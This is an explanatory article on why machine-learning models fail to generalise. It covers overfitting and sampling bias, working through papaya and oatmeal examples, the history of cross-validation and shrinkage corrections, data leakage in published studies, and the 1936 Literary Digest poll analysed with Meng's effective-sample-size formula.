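# Generalisation to unseen data in machine learning, and how overfitting and sampling bias undermine it

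## What it means for a model to generalise

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of using one written by a programmer. This rule, called a model, takes an input, such as the words of an e-mail or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as "spam" or "frog". The model is used to make predictions for new inputs, since the examples used to build it already came with answers. It generalises if its performance on those examples carries over to new inputs.

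A model's performance can fail to carry over to new data for two main reasons. One is overfitting, where the model fits patterns that arose by chance in its training examples and will not recur. The other is sampling bias, where some kinds of case are too common in the training examples and others are rare or missing. The two problems need different remedies, and telling them apart requires a few definitions.

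### One task and its vocabulary

The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) begins with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict from colour and softness which ones in the market are tasty. The newcomer buys some papayas and eats them. Each papaya provides one example, which pairs an input (its colour and softness) with a label (1 for tasty, 0 for not). A model is any function that turns a colour and a softness into a 0 or a 1.

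A loss measures how bad each prediction is, given the true label. The zero–one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the fraction of mistakes. Other losses weight a false alarm more heavily than a miss, or use the squared distance from the right answer when the label is a number. The fraction of mistakes is enough here.

The training error of a model h on a sample S of n examples is

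L_S(h) = (number of examples in S that h gets wrong) / n.

Anyone who has the sample and the model can compute the model's error on that sample. People care about the true error, L_D(h), which is the probability that the model h mislabels a new example drawn from the source distribution D. D is the probability distribution that the examples come from, so it determines how likely the market is to offer each combination of colour, softness and taste. If two papayas can look and feel identical but taste different, even the best possible model has a true error above zero.

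The two errors are linked by the assumption that examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same D. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) give the example of repeatedly picking one voter uniformly at random from all eligible American voters. A bag of papayas from a single tree would violate the assumption, since the fruits resemble one another more than separate draws from the market would.

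### A model with no training errors and no use

A low training error is easy to get. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine papayas spread evenly over a square of area 2, whose axes are colour and softness, with the tasty ones filling an inner square of area 1. Their model is a lookup table that returns the recorded label if a papaya exactly matches one in the sample, and 0 otherwise.

A model that stores its training papayas in a table has zero training error on any sample. But colour and softness vary continuously, so a new papaya matches a stored one with probability zero, and the model in effect labels every new papaya "not tasty". Half of all papayas are tasty, so its true error is 1/2, and adding a million papayas to the table would not change that. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also give the example of a spam filter that stores every past spam message and blocks exact copies. It fails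 in the same way, because it misses a message with one changed word.

All the labels in the papaya sample were correct, so noise did not cause the overfitting. Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, calls it a common misconception that noise causes overfitting, though noise can make it worse. His example also shows that overfitting should be judged against what the same method could have achieved. A model that scores 100% on its training examples and 50% on new ones has overfitted if the method could have produced a model that scores 75% on both.

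The generalisation gap is the difference L_D − L_S, which is 50 percentage points for the lookup table. A model that always answers 0 has no gap on average, since it is wrong about half the time on both old and new papayas. Hardt and Recht point out that such constant models generalise perfectly but are almost always useless. On the island, this model and the lookup table make identical predictions for every new papaya, despite their different gaps. So a small gap is useful only when the training error is also small.

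The usual check is a test set, which is kept out of the fitting and used only to estimate the true error. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains why this works and using the training error does not. Once the model is fixed, its error on fresh examples is an ordinary sample average, but its training error is a biased estimate because the fitting procedure picked the model for doing well on the training examples. For a fixed model and n fresh i.i.d. examples, Hardt and Recht derive from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, that the true error exceeds the measured error by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). This bound applies only to new cases from D. With 10,000 test examples, the true error is less than about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error in at least 95% of such draws.

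### Why nobody can observe the distribution of unseen cases

Samples contain only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A colour image of 32×32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel, and each can take 256 values, so there are 256^3072 possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 7,398 zeros. CIFAR-10, a dataset researchers have used for years to test image classifiers, contains 60,000 of them. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky divides these into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

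The comparison overstates the difficulty somewhat. Nearly all of those possible images look like television static, and no classifier will ever be used on them. Real inputs are concentrated in a small part of the space, which is why even simple methods can recognise handwritten digits. Domingos calls this the "blessing of non-uniformity". But the sample is also the only evidence of which inputs lie in that small part and how often each occurs.

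A second obstacle is time, because no sampling scheme can draw from data that does not exist yet. A spam filter fitted today will have to classify messages that people have not yet written, including some from spammers trying to get past filters.

Data collection is also always selective. Hardt and Recht note that in a survey of voters some people are unreachable and others decline to answer, and that for "spoken sentences in English" it is hard even to say what a random sample would be. The images in CIFAR-10 are a labelled subset of a larger collection that groups at MIT and New York University gathered from the web, according to Krizhevsky's *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009). A scene that nobody photographed and put online could not be included. The dataset's makers also chose to include exactly 6,000 images in each of its ten classes, so frogs are as common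 in it as cars.

The target distribution D′ is the distribution of cases on which people use the model, and L_D′ is the model's true error on those cases. D is unknown, but the people collecting data can usually sample from it again, whereas they may have no samples from D′ until the model is in use.

### The no-free-lunch argument

Even perfect sampling leaves the problem, which goes back to the philosopher David Hume, of what justifies inferring the unseen from the seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, make this precise with an example small enough to write out in full. They describe bowls of oatmeal by whether they are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. These three binary features give eight possible bowls, each of which is either tasty (T) or not (N).

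Suppose someone has tried five of the eight and all five were N. The remaining three could turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. One rule extends the pattern and predicts N for all three, while a contrary rule predicts T.

| True labels of the three untried bowls | Errors of the rule "predict N" | Errors of the rule "predict T" |
|---|---|---|
| N N N | 0 | 3 |
| N N T | 1 | 2 |
| N T N | 1 | 2 |
| T N N | 1 | 2 |
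| N T T | 2 | 1 |
| T N T | 2 | 1 |
| T T N | 2 | 1 |
| T T T | 3 | 0 |
| Total, out of 24 predictions | 12 | 12 |

Both rules average 50%, and so does every other rule, because whatever three labels a rule predicts, one row matches them all, three rows differ in one label, three differ in two and one differs in all three. The labels of the first five bowls make no difference, since all eight rows are consistent with any labels for those five.

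David Wolpert proved general versions of this in the 1990s. If every possible way of labelling the inputs counts equally, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set. Cross-validation, a routine method for choosing among algorithms, holds out parts of the data in turn and keeps the algorithm that makes the fewest errors on them. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) argues that over all possible labellings, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it.

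Domingos objects that the eight rows are not equally likely, because the functions people want to learn are not drawn uniformly from all mathematical possibilities. He adds that even assumptions as loose as "similar inputs have similar labels" often help a great deal. Other critics, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, argue more sharply that weighting all the rows equally means assuming that the next label is a coin toss however many examples have come before, which leaves nothing to learn.

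Wolpert accepts more of this than you would expect from his slogan. He uses the uniform weighting as a mathematical tool and does not recommend it as a belief about the world. But he argues that the world being non-uniform is not enough to justify preferring one rule, because a non-uniform world could favour the contrary rule just as well. Anyone who prefers one algorithm needs an argument that the real distribution of problems suits it.

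Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert too needs an argument for the equal weighting behind his equivalence claim, and has not given one. Without the weighting, a weaker claim still holds. For any algorithm that produces a model from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one model over another that fits the data equally well.

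They go on to argue that many standard methods need more than data. Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the model with the lowest training error, also needs a class of candidate models. For a finite class F and n i.i.d. examples from any distribution D, the expected true error of the chosen model exceeds that of the best model in F by at most √(ln|F| / 2n). With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 1.9 percentage points. By the same mathematics, picking the candidate with the highest training error leads towards the worst model in the class as n grows. Given the class, there is therefore a good reason to minimise training error rather than maximise it.

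Both results are theorems, so they must be consistent. If labels are assigned by coin toss, the guarantee still holds, but over a large set of inputs the best model in any modest class is wrong about half the time, so getting close to it is useless. The guarantee doesn't establish whether the class contains a good model for the task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that justifying the class leads back to Hume's problem. Wolpert also objects that such guarantees count inputs already in the training set and average over samples nobody drew, so they can't justify any preference, given the data in hand, without an assumption about the distribution of problems. His logic seems right, but the objection matters little in practice, since anyone who chooses a class already assumes that something in it will work.

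The reply also depends on i.i.d. sampling, which is itself an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call it a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, alluding to Hume's phrase. The guarantee covers only new draws from D, so it does not apply when people use the model on cases from D′.

### Two gaps in one subtraction

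The distance between the error on a developer's screen and the error in use splits into two parts:

L_D′ − L_S = (L_D − L_S) + (L_D′ − L_D)

The algebra is simple because L_D cancels, but the split is useful because the two brackets have different causes. The first is the generalisation gap, which is the difference between loss on the sample and loss on the distribution behind it. Overfitting appears in this bracket. The second is the difference in loss between two distributions, and it is not caused by chance in the sample. Sampling bias appears here, along with any other distribution shift, such as a change in the cases after collection ended.

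Suppose the newcomer fits a model to papayas from the harbour market and then uses it all over the island. The model gets 2% of the training papayas wrong, 8% of new papayas from the same market and 20% of papayas island-wide. The island-wide error is 18 percentage points higher than the training error, with 6 points from the first bracket (training papayas to new market papayas) and 12 from the second (new market papayas to papayas island-wide).

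Suppose the newcomer returns to the harbour and tastes a hundred times as many. If the method has limited capacity, meaning that it cannot fit arbitrary labels as the lookup table can, chance patterns average out and the first bracket, the gap between training error and true error at the harbour, shrinks. Hardt and Recht give 1/√n as the typical rate, so a hundredfold increase in the sample cuts a gap of 6 percentage points to about 0.6. The training error might rise from 2% to 3.4%, because chance patterns are harder to fit in a large sample, while the true error at the harbour falls from 8% to 4%.

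Enlarging the harbour sample does not shrink the second bracket in the same way. Suppose a quarter of the island's papayas belong to a hill variety that nobody sells at the harbour, and the model gets 56% of those wrong. The other three quarters are like the harbour's. With the original sample, the island-wide error was 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 56% = 20%. With the larger sample, it falls to 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 56% = 17%, if the model's answers on the hill variety stay the same. The second bracket, however, grows from 20 − 8 = 12 points to 17 − 4 = 13. Adding a basket of labelled hill papayas would help at once, because harbour papayas provide no labels for the hill variety, however many are sampled.

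A large first bracket does not prove that another model would have done better. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that deep neural networks often do far better on training data than on held-out data, even when they are the best predictors available. The second bracket can be negative if the cases in use are easier than the collected ones.

The two are also measured differently. A random split of the collected data is enough to estimate the first. Estimating the second requires either labelled cases from the place of use or an assumption about how D and D′ are related. Dive into Deep Learning states that without one of these, nothing can be concluded about the new distribution.

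### Why the problem is central

Hardt and Recht divide the work of building a model into three questions: which class of models to search (representation), how to find a good model in that class (optimisation), and whether its performance carries over to unseen cases (generalisation). All three are hard, and they interact, since a richer class can make optimisation easier and generalisation less certain. But textbooks and lecturers single out generalisation. Dive into Deep Learning calls it the fundamental problem of machine learning. After covering fitting and optimisation, a lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare deep-learning course told students that generalisation is "all we actually care about".

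The reason is partly that the model is meant for new cases, and partly that developers can check some things more easily than others. They can tell from the training error whether the optimiser worked and whether the class is rich enough to fit the examples, but whether it is the right class for new cases is already a question about generalisation. Domingos remarks that in most optimisation problems people can evaluate the function they want to optimise, but here they cannot, so training error is a stand-in for it. Developers can estimate L_D by setting aside some of their examples as a test set, but to estimate L_D′ they need to collect examples from the hills.

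## Prediction formulas that failed on new people, and cross-validation (1931–1983)

Psychologists and educational researchers encountered the generalisation gap decades before machine learning was a field. They wanted to predict one number about a person, such as a college grade, from several others, such as test scores. They used multiple regression, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the scores whose weights minimise the squared error over a sample of people with known outcomes. They judged the formula by the multiple correlation R, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes in that same sample.

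In 1931 Larson randomly divided the sample of an educational study, fitted the weights of a prediction formula on one part and tested them on the other. The correlation between predicted and actual values fell because of overfitting, and Larson called the fall "shrinkage", according to the history in Stone (1974), *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*. Herzberg (1969) explains in *The Parameters of Cross-Validation* that choosing weights to minimise squared error is the same as choosing them to maximise the correlation in the sample used for fitting.

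Larson offered a formula for correcting R without a second sample, and Wherry improved it the same year. With n people and p coefficients (the weights plus a constant), its modern form is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1)/(n − p).

Suppose a researcher fits 10 coefficients to 50 people and gets R = 0.70. The adjusted R² is 0.375, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.61. Statistical software still reports this correction, but Herzberg points out that few users need the quantity it estimates. The 0.61 is an estimate for the best possible weights, which could be found only by fitting the whole population. The researcher's weights come from 50 people and will do worse. Lord in 1950 and Nicholson in 1960 derived a correction for those weights. It takes the term that adjusted R² subtracts from 1 and multiplies it by (n + p)/n, where n is the number of people and p the number of coefficients.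 This lowers the estimated correlation to 0.50.

Horst's 1941 study of success in marriage found that the drop in accuracy from an "original" sample to a "check" sample depended strongly on how the predictor had been built, a factor that no formula of this kind covered. To reduce this drop, Horst proposed replacing a long list of measurements with a few weighted sums that capture most of the variation among them (their largest principal components) and fitting weights only to those. Fitting fewer coefficients makes the predictor less sensitive to chance patterns in the sample. Herzberg reports that this method consistently did best when Burket compared five methods on subsamples of a large dataset in 1964.

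In 1951 Mosier, Cureton, Katzell and Wherry contributed papers to a symposium on "the need and means of cross-validation", and Herzberg traces the term to Mosier's paper. It then meant a single check of weights from one sample on a second. "Double cross-validation" meant swapping the two samples and repeating the process. Both methods fitted each set of weights to only part of the data, and weights fitted to 25 people are worse than weights fitted to 50.

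### How far training error flatters a least-squares fit

If the model is correct, we can calculate the exact size of the effect. Suppose each outcome is a linear function of the inputs, with p unknown coefficients, plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The loss is now the squared error.

Think of the n outcomes as one point in n-dimensional space. By varying the p coefficients, the model can reach only a p-dimensional flat subspace, and least squares picks the point in it nearest to the observed outcomes. The true function already lies in the subspace, so the fit reproduces it exactly and adds whatever part of the noise also lies there. Noise has an expected squared length of σ² in each of the n directions, so the fit absorbs pσ² of it and leaves (n − p)σ² as residuals. Dividing by n gives

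expected training error = σ²(1 − p/n).

Now keep the inputs as they were and draw fresh outcomes. The new noise contributes nσ². The old noise that the fit absorbed is still in the predictions and contributes another pσ². The two are independent, so they add:

expected error on fresh outcomes = σ²(1 + p/n).

The difference, 2pσ²/n, is called the optimism of the training error. The factor of 2 arises because fitting noise lowers the average error on the old outcomes by pσ²/n and raises it on new outcomes by the same amount.

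With n = 50 and p = 10, the training error averages 0.8σ² and the error on fresh outcomes averages 1.2σ², which is 50% higher. Someone who knew the true coefficients would average σ² on both. The ratio 1.2/0.8 is (n + p)/(n − p). Multiplying Wherry's correction by the later factor of Lord and Nicholson gives the same ratio, apart from a factor of (n − 1)/n. Each useless coefficient lowers the expected training error by σ²/n and raises the expected error on fresh outcomes by the same amount. A useful coefficient can reduce the error on fresh outcomes by more than the σ²/n it adds, which is the bias–variance trade-off covered in a later section.

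New people, however, bring new inputs as well as new outcomes. For inputs with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, give the additional expected error as

(pσ²/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1).

In the example this is only 0.056σ², for a total of about 1.26σ². With 40 coefficients and the same 50 people, it rises to about 3.6σ². The training error is then 0.2σ², the error at the old inputs 1.8σ² and the error on new people 5.4σ². The error is larger on new people because some of them have combinations of scores that the sample barely covered, where mistakes in the coefficients affect predictions most. The formula comes from Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, who prove that random inputs increase both the bias and the variance of least squares. Psychologists had already met the same problem. Darlington's 1968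 version of the shrinkage correction, which allows for new inputs, lowers the researcher's correlation further, from 0.50 to 0.46.

### Cross-validation as an algorithm

These formulas hold for a correctly specified linear model fitted by least squares. Testing on held-out cases doesn't require those conditions, and by the 1960s statisticians had found a way to do it without giving up half the sample. Mosteller and Tukey described the method in 1968, writing that it "squeezes the data almost dry". The analyst sets one case aside, fits the model to the rest, tests it on that case, and repeats the process for every case.

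The general version, K-fold cross-validation, works as follows.

1. Divide the n cases at random into K equal groups, called folds. Ten is a common choice.
2. Set the first fold aside and carry out the whole fitting procedure on the other K − 1.
3. Predict the cases in the first fold with the resulting model and record the loss on each.
4. Do the same for every other fold, so that each case has one loss, from a model fitted without it.
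5. Average the n losses. This average is the cross-validation estimate of the true error.
6. Fit the model to be used on all n cases.

Mosteller and Tukey's scheme is the case K = n, known as leave-one-out. Cross-validation still slightly overestimates the error, because the models in step 2 are fitted to fewer cases than the final one. In the example with Gaussian inputs, the final model has an expected error of 1.26σ². Splitting the 50 people into two folds would give an average estimate of about 1.71σ², compared with 1.29σ² for ten folds and just over 1.26σ² for leave-one-out. Most methods need n separate fits for leave-one-out, which was a serious obstacle in 1968. Least squares needs only one, because simple algebra converts each case's ordinary residual into the residual it would have had if left out.

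Stone's 1974 paper made cross-validation a way of choosing a predictor as well as testing one. One of his examples fits a straight line by least squares and then multiplies its slope by a number α between 0 and 1. Training error is always lowest at α = 1, because least squares chose the slope that minimises it. Cross-validation gives an α close to 1 when the input and the outcome are strongly correlated, and flattens the line almost completely when the correlation is near zero and the fitted slope is mostly noise.

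When a researcher chooses the predictor with the lowest measured error, that error tends to be lower than the predictor's true error. Suppose a researcher tests 20 classifiers, each with a true error of 50%, on 100 held-out cases. Each measured error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 will be about 41% on average, so the chosen classifier will usually look better than chance. Stone's remedy was a "two-deep" analysis. It leaves out one case, uses cross-validation on the remaining n − 1 to choose a predictor, tests that predictor on the case left out, and repeats this for all n cases. With 50 cases, that takes 50 × 49 = 2,450 fits for each candidate. Stone also preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

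### Akaike's criterion and Efron's bootstrap

Refitting a model thousands of times was expensive in the 1970s, and the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to avoid it for a wide class of models. His criterion, published in 1974 and now called AIC, applies to any model that assigns a probability to the data. The logarithm of that probability, log L, measures fit, and

AIC = −2 log L + 2p,

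with lower values better. The reasoning is the same as for the optimism formula. A model with p fitted parameters looks better on its own data than it will on new data, and for large samples the expected difference, on this scale, is about 2p. In a linear model with Gaussian noise of known variance, −2 log L is the training error times n/σ², plus a constant. Multiplying AIC by σ²/n therefore gives the training error plus 2pσ²/n, exactly the correction derived above.

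Stone's 1977 paper *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-validation and Akaike's Criterion* showed that cross-validation and Akaike's criterion (AIC) tend to choose the same model in large samples. This made AIC look less like an arbitrary penalty and more like a quick approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation. AIC is still useful when a model is slow to fit. But the lecture notes *Estimating Error and Selecting Models* point out that it cannot be applied to predictors with no likelihood, such as random forests, which average many decision trees. AIC also counts only the parameters in the final model, so if a researcher searches 1,000 measurements for the best 10, it greatly understates how many chances there were to fit noise.

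Bradley Efron's bootstrap estimates what would happen with many samples from the population by treating the one available sample as if it were the population. The researcher draws n cases from it at random, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and fits the model to this new sample. The researcher then subtracts the model's error on the new sample from its error on the original sample. Averaged over many repetitions, this difference estimates the optimism, and the researcher adds it to the training error to estimate the true error.

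The two samples overlap, which makes this estimate too favourable. The chance that a given case is missing from a bootstrap sample is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 36.8%, so each model has seen some 63.2% of the cases. In 1983 Efron proposed using only the cases each model had missed, and offsetting the pessimism that comes from fitting to fewer distinct cases by averaging in the training error:

0.368 × training error + 0.632 × error on missed cases.

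This works badly for a model that memorises. The papaya lookup table has no training error, so if the labels were coin tosses, the formula would estimate an error rate of 0.632 × 50%, or 31.6%, when the true rate is 50%. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) revised the weights to handle heavy overfitting. They describe cross-validation as nearly unbiased but often highly variable, and in their simulations the improvement from the bootstrap was roughly equivalent to having a 60% larger training set.

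### The error of a procedure, or of one model

Bates and colleagues proved that, for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average true error of a fitting procedure more accurately than the true error of the particular model fitted to the data. The average is taken over all the models that the procedure would produce from other samples of the same size. Most people who run cross-validation take the result as the error of the model they are about to use.

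The proof uses the fact that, in a linear model with Gaussian noise, the least-squares coefficients and the residuals are statistically independent once the inputs are fixed. The true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. The cross-validation score therefore gives no indication of whether the fitted coefficients happen to be unusually bad. Bates and colleagues point out that if two datasets have the same inputs but different outcomes, the score from the second is as good a guide to the error of the model fitted to the first as the first dataset's own score.

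The theorem covers only that setting. If the number of coefficients p stays fixed while the number of cases n grows, the distinction shrinks faster than the random error in the estimate. The distinction matters when there are many coefficients relative to the number of cases. The paper shows that the bootstrap and the AIC-type corrections have the same property, so switching between them does not help. Someone comparing two methods probably wants the average anyway, and someone deploying one model can test it, without refitting, on cases kept aside.

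Cross-validation also tends to look more precise than it is. The usual error bar treats the n losses as independent, but they are correlated because every case is used for both training and testing. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 inputs, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. They proposed repeating the whole cross-validation on many subsets of the data to see how much the estimate varies. This takes so much computation that researchers are still working on ways to speed it up, as in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026).

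### Leakage

None of these refinements helps if information about the held-out cases gets into the fitting. This is called leakage, and it is easy to cause by accident. The Stanford University lecture notes *K-fold cross-validation* describe a typical mistake. A researcher has 1,000 gene measurements for each of 200 people and wants to predict who has cancer. The researcher uses all 200 people to pick the 20 genes most strongly associated with cancer, then runs ten-fold cross-validation on a model with those genes. The researcher has already used the held-out people's labels to select the genes, even though the folds look properly separated.

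In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulate a severe case of this problem. The simulation has 50 cases in two equal classes and 5,000 inputs of pure noise, so every classifier has a true error of 50%. They keep the 100 inputs most correlated with the labels across all 50 cases, then cross-validate a classifier that gives each case the label of its nearest neighbour. The average cross-validation error is 3%.

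A rough calculation helps explain the number. With 50 cases, the correlation between a noise input and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The top 100 out of 5,000 inputs are the most extreme 2%, so each has a correlation of at least about 0.33, positive or negative. On each of these inputs, the two classes differ by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Together, the 100 inputs separate the classes by more than six standard deviations, but only in these 50 cases. Holding out five cases after the selection doesn't remove the pattern, because the inputs were selected using all 50 cases and so the pattern fits those five too.

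The remedy is to select the inputs in step 2 of the algorithm, choosing 100 for each fold without using that fold's data. The estimate then returns to about 50%. According to the textbook, cross-validation must cover every modelling step except screening that ignores the labels, such as keeping the inputs that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that exception, because such screening still uses the held-out inputs and can bias the estimate.

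Researchers are most tempted to select features outside the resampling when a proper analysis gives disappointing results. *A Case Study*, a chapter section on feature selection, describes a researcher with 75 samples from each of two classes, about 10,000 measurements per sample and a target of 80% accuracy. A broad search with proper cross-validation reached just under 60%. Selecting features outside the resampling can make the classes in such data look separable, as the chapter's simulation shows using pure noise of the same dimensions.

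Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, investigated how common such errors are in published science. Their 2023 paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

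These totals can't be used to estimate an overall rate, because the reviewers looked for problems where someone suspected them. The share of affected papers also varied widely, from 16 of 62 in one radiology review to 156 of 171 in a review of legal prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage also covers more than the selection error above. Some of the papers had no test set, a mistake that Larson had avoided in 1931. Others used information that would be missing in practice, such as a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. A study of tissue images used different images of the same patient in the training and test sets, although its claim was about new patients. The definition also includes drawing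 the test set from the wrong population, which is sampling bias and can't be revealed by a random split of the sample.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran the analyses in one field, the prediction of civil wars, where several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old standard method. All four papers that made this comparison had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, which nobody could have found by reading the papers alone, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

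## Large samples that misrepresent the population, and reweighting (1936–2007)

A random split like Larson's can expose overfitting but not sampling bias, because the bias affects both parts of the sample alike. Pollsters encountered this problem on a large scale in 1936, and statisticians and economists later developed corrections that machine-learning researchers adopted.

The *Literary Digest* was an American magazine that polled voters by post and had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election since 1916. In 1936 it mailed ballots to ten million people, taking most of the names from telephone directories and car registration lists. That August it forecast that the country would know the popular vote "to within a fraction of 1 percent" (quoted in Bit by Bit's *Representation*). About 2.4 million ballots came back, with 54% for the Republican, Alf Landon, and 41% for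 the Democratic president, Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt then won 61% of the vote, and Landon won only 8 of the 531 electoral votes that decide the election.

For a random sample of that size, the usual margin of error is 0.06 percentage points. If the editors had split their ballots into two random halves, Roosevelt's share in one half would probably have been within 0.13 points of his share in the other, and both would have been wrong by about 20 points. Two new polling firms did better with far smaller samples. Just before the election, Time listed George Gallup's forecast of 40 states for Roosevelt and Archibald Crossley's forecast of 37.

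### The mailing list and the people who replied

Gallup blamed the mailing list for over-representing people with cars and telephones, who in the Depression were richer than average, and richer people tended to vote Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, traces how textbooks repeated this explanation for decades, although Gallup's own organisation had collected evidence against it. In May 1937 its interviewers asked people how they had voted, whether they owned a car or a telephone, and whether they had received and returned a *Digest* ballot.

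The political scientist Peverill Squire analysed the answers in 1988. Lusinchi later reanalysed them, weighting them to match the election result and the known rates of car and telephone ownership.

| Owned | Voted for Roosevelt | Roosevelt supporters who returned their ballot | Landon supporters who returned their ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and telephone | 46.4% | 16.9% | 34.5% |
| Car only | 59.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
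| Telephone only | 61.9% | 22.8% | 30.3% |
| Neither | 72.5% | 24.5% | 40.5% |

Owners were less likely to support Roosevelt than other voters were, but 53.9% of them still voted for him. In every row, Landon's supporters were more likely than Roosevelt's to return their ballots, although the difference is statistically significant only in the top row. Lusinchi suggests that the poll gave people who disliked Roosevelt's New Deal a way to say so.

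Of the votes for the two main candidates, Roosevelt won 62.5% in the election and 42.9% in the poll. Lusinchi estimates that Roosevelt had 56.6% support among all ten million people on the mailing list. The list therefore accounts for 5.9 points of the error, and the difference between people who replied and those who did not accounts for the other 13.7. Squire's rough calculation had attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to the difference between those two groups.

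The data are too weak to establish exactly how much of the error came from the mailing list and how much from nonresponse. Only 764 people in the 1937 survey remembered getting a ballot, and 64% of them said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24%. Nobody knows how the nonrespondents voted, so Lusinchi assumed that the survey was wrong about them in the same way as it was about respondents. Without that adjustment, Roosevelt's support on the mailing list comes out at 60.6%, and the list accounts for only about 2 points of the error. But Squire and Lusinchi agree that if everyone on the list had replied, the *Digest* would have forecast a Roosevelt win.

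The editors had seen signs of the problem in 1932, when they warned readers that too few ballots had come back from Democratic voters in Massachusetts and Rhode Island. In their article of 31 October 1936 on the poll's final returns, reprinted in History Matters' *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897*, they recalled that warning but declined to repeat it. They presented the new figures as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted".

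### How 2.4 million ballots can be worth six

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact formula for errors of this kind in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). In a population of N people, each person has an answer G, such as 1 for a Roosevelt voter and 0 for anyone else. R is 1 for each person in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and f is the fraction of the population sampled.

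The sample mean is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population mean of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is always 0 or 1. So

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and giving the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The formula is pure algebra and holds for any sample, provided that people's recorded answers are true.

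About 45.6 million people voted in 1936, so the *Digest* had ballots from a fraction f = 0.052 of them, if everyone who replied also voted. The second factor is then 4.26. Roosevelt's 60.8% share of the vote gives σ = 0.488, and the error was 40.9% − 60.8% = −19.9 points. The correlation is therefore ρ = −0.096, which looks small but corresponds to a sample containing about 7.8% of Landon's voters and 3.5% of Roosevelt's.

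A simple random sample of m people has an expected squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the squared error of the poll gives

m = σ²/error² = 0.238/0.0396 ≈ 6.

A random sample of six voters would have had the same typical error as the *Digest*'s 2.4 million ballots. Meng calls the size of such an equivalent random sample the effective sample size.

Random sampling works well because it keeps the correlation ρ tiny, typically 1/√(N − 1) for a population of N people, or about 0.00015 for the voters of 1936. The *Digest*'s correlation was about 645 times larger, so its error was 645 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. The same correlation therefore produces a larger error, relative to a random sample of the same size, in a large country than in a small one. For the 2016 presidential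 election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large survey and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

Such comparisons assume that ρ stays fixed as the sample size changes, which may not be realistic. If the *Digest* had doubled its sample by doubling the reply rate of both candidates' supporters, the error would have stayed at 20 points and ρ would have grown in magnitude to −0.139.

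Bradley and colleagues applied Meng's formula to vaccination surveys in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, its estimate of the share of American adults with at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine was 17 percentage points higher than official records showed. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses was 14 points too high, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people came close to the official figure. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. Its weights corrected for age and gender but not for education or race. This omission cannot fully explain the error, because the Census Bureau did weight by education and race and its estimate was still too high.

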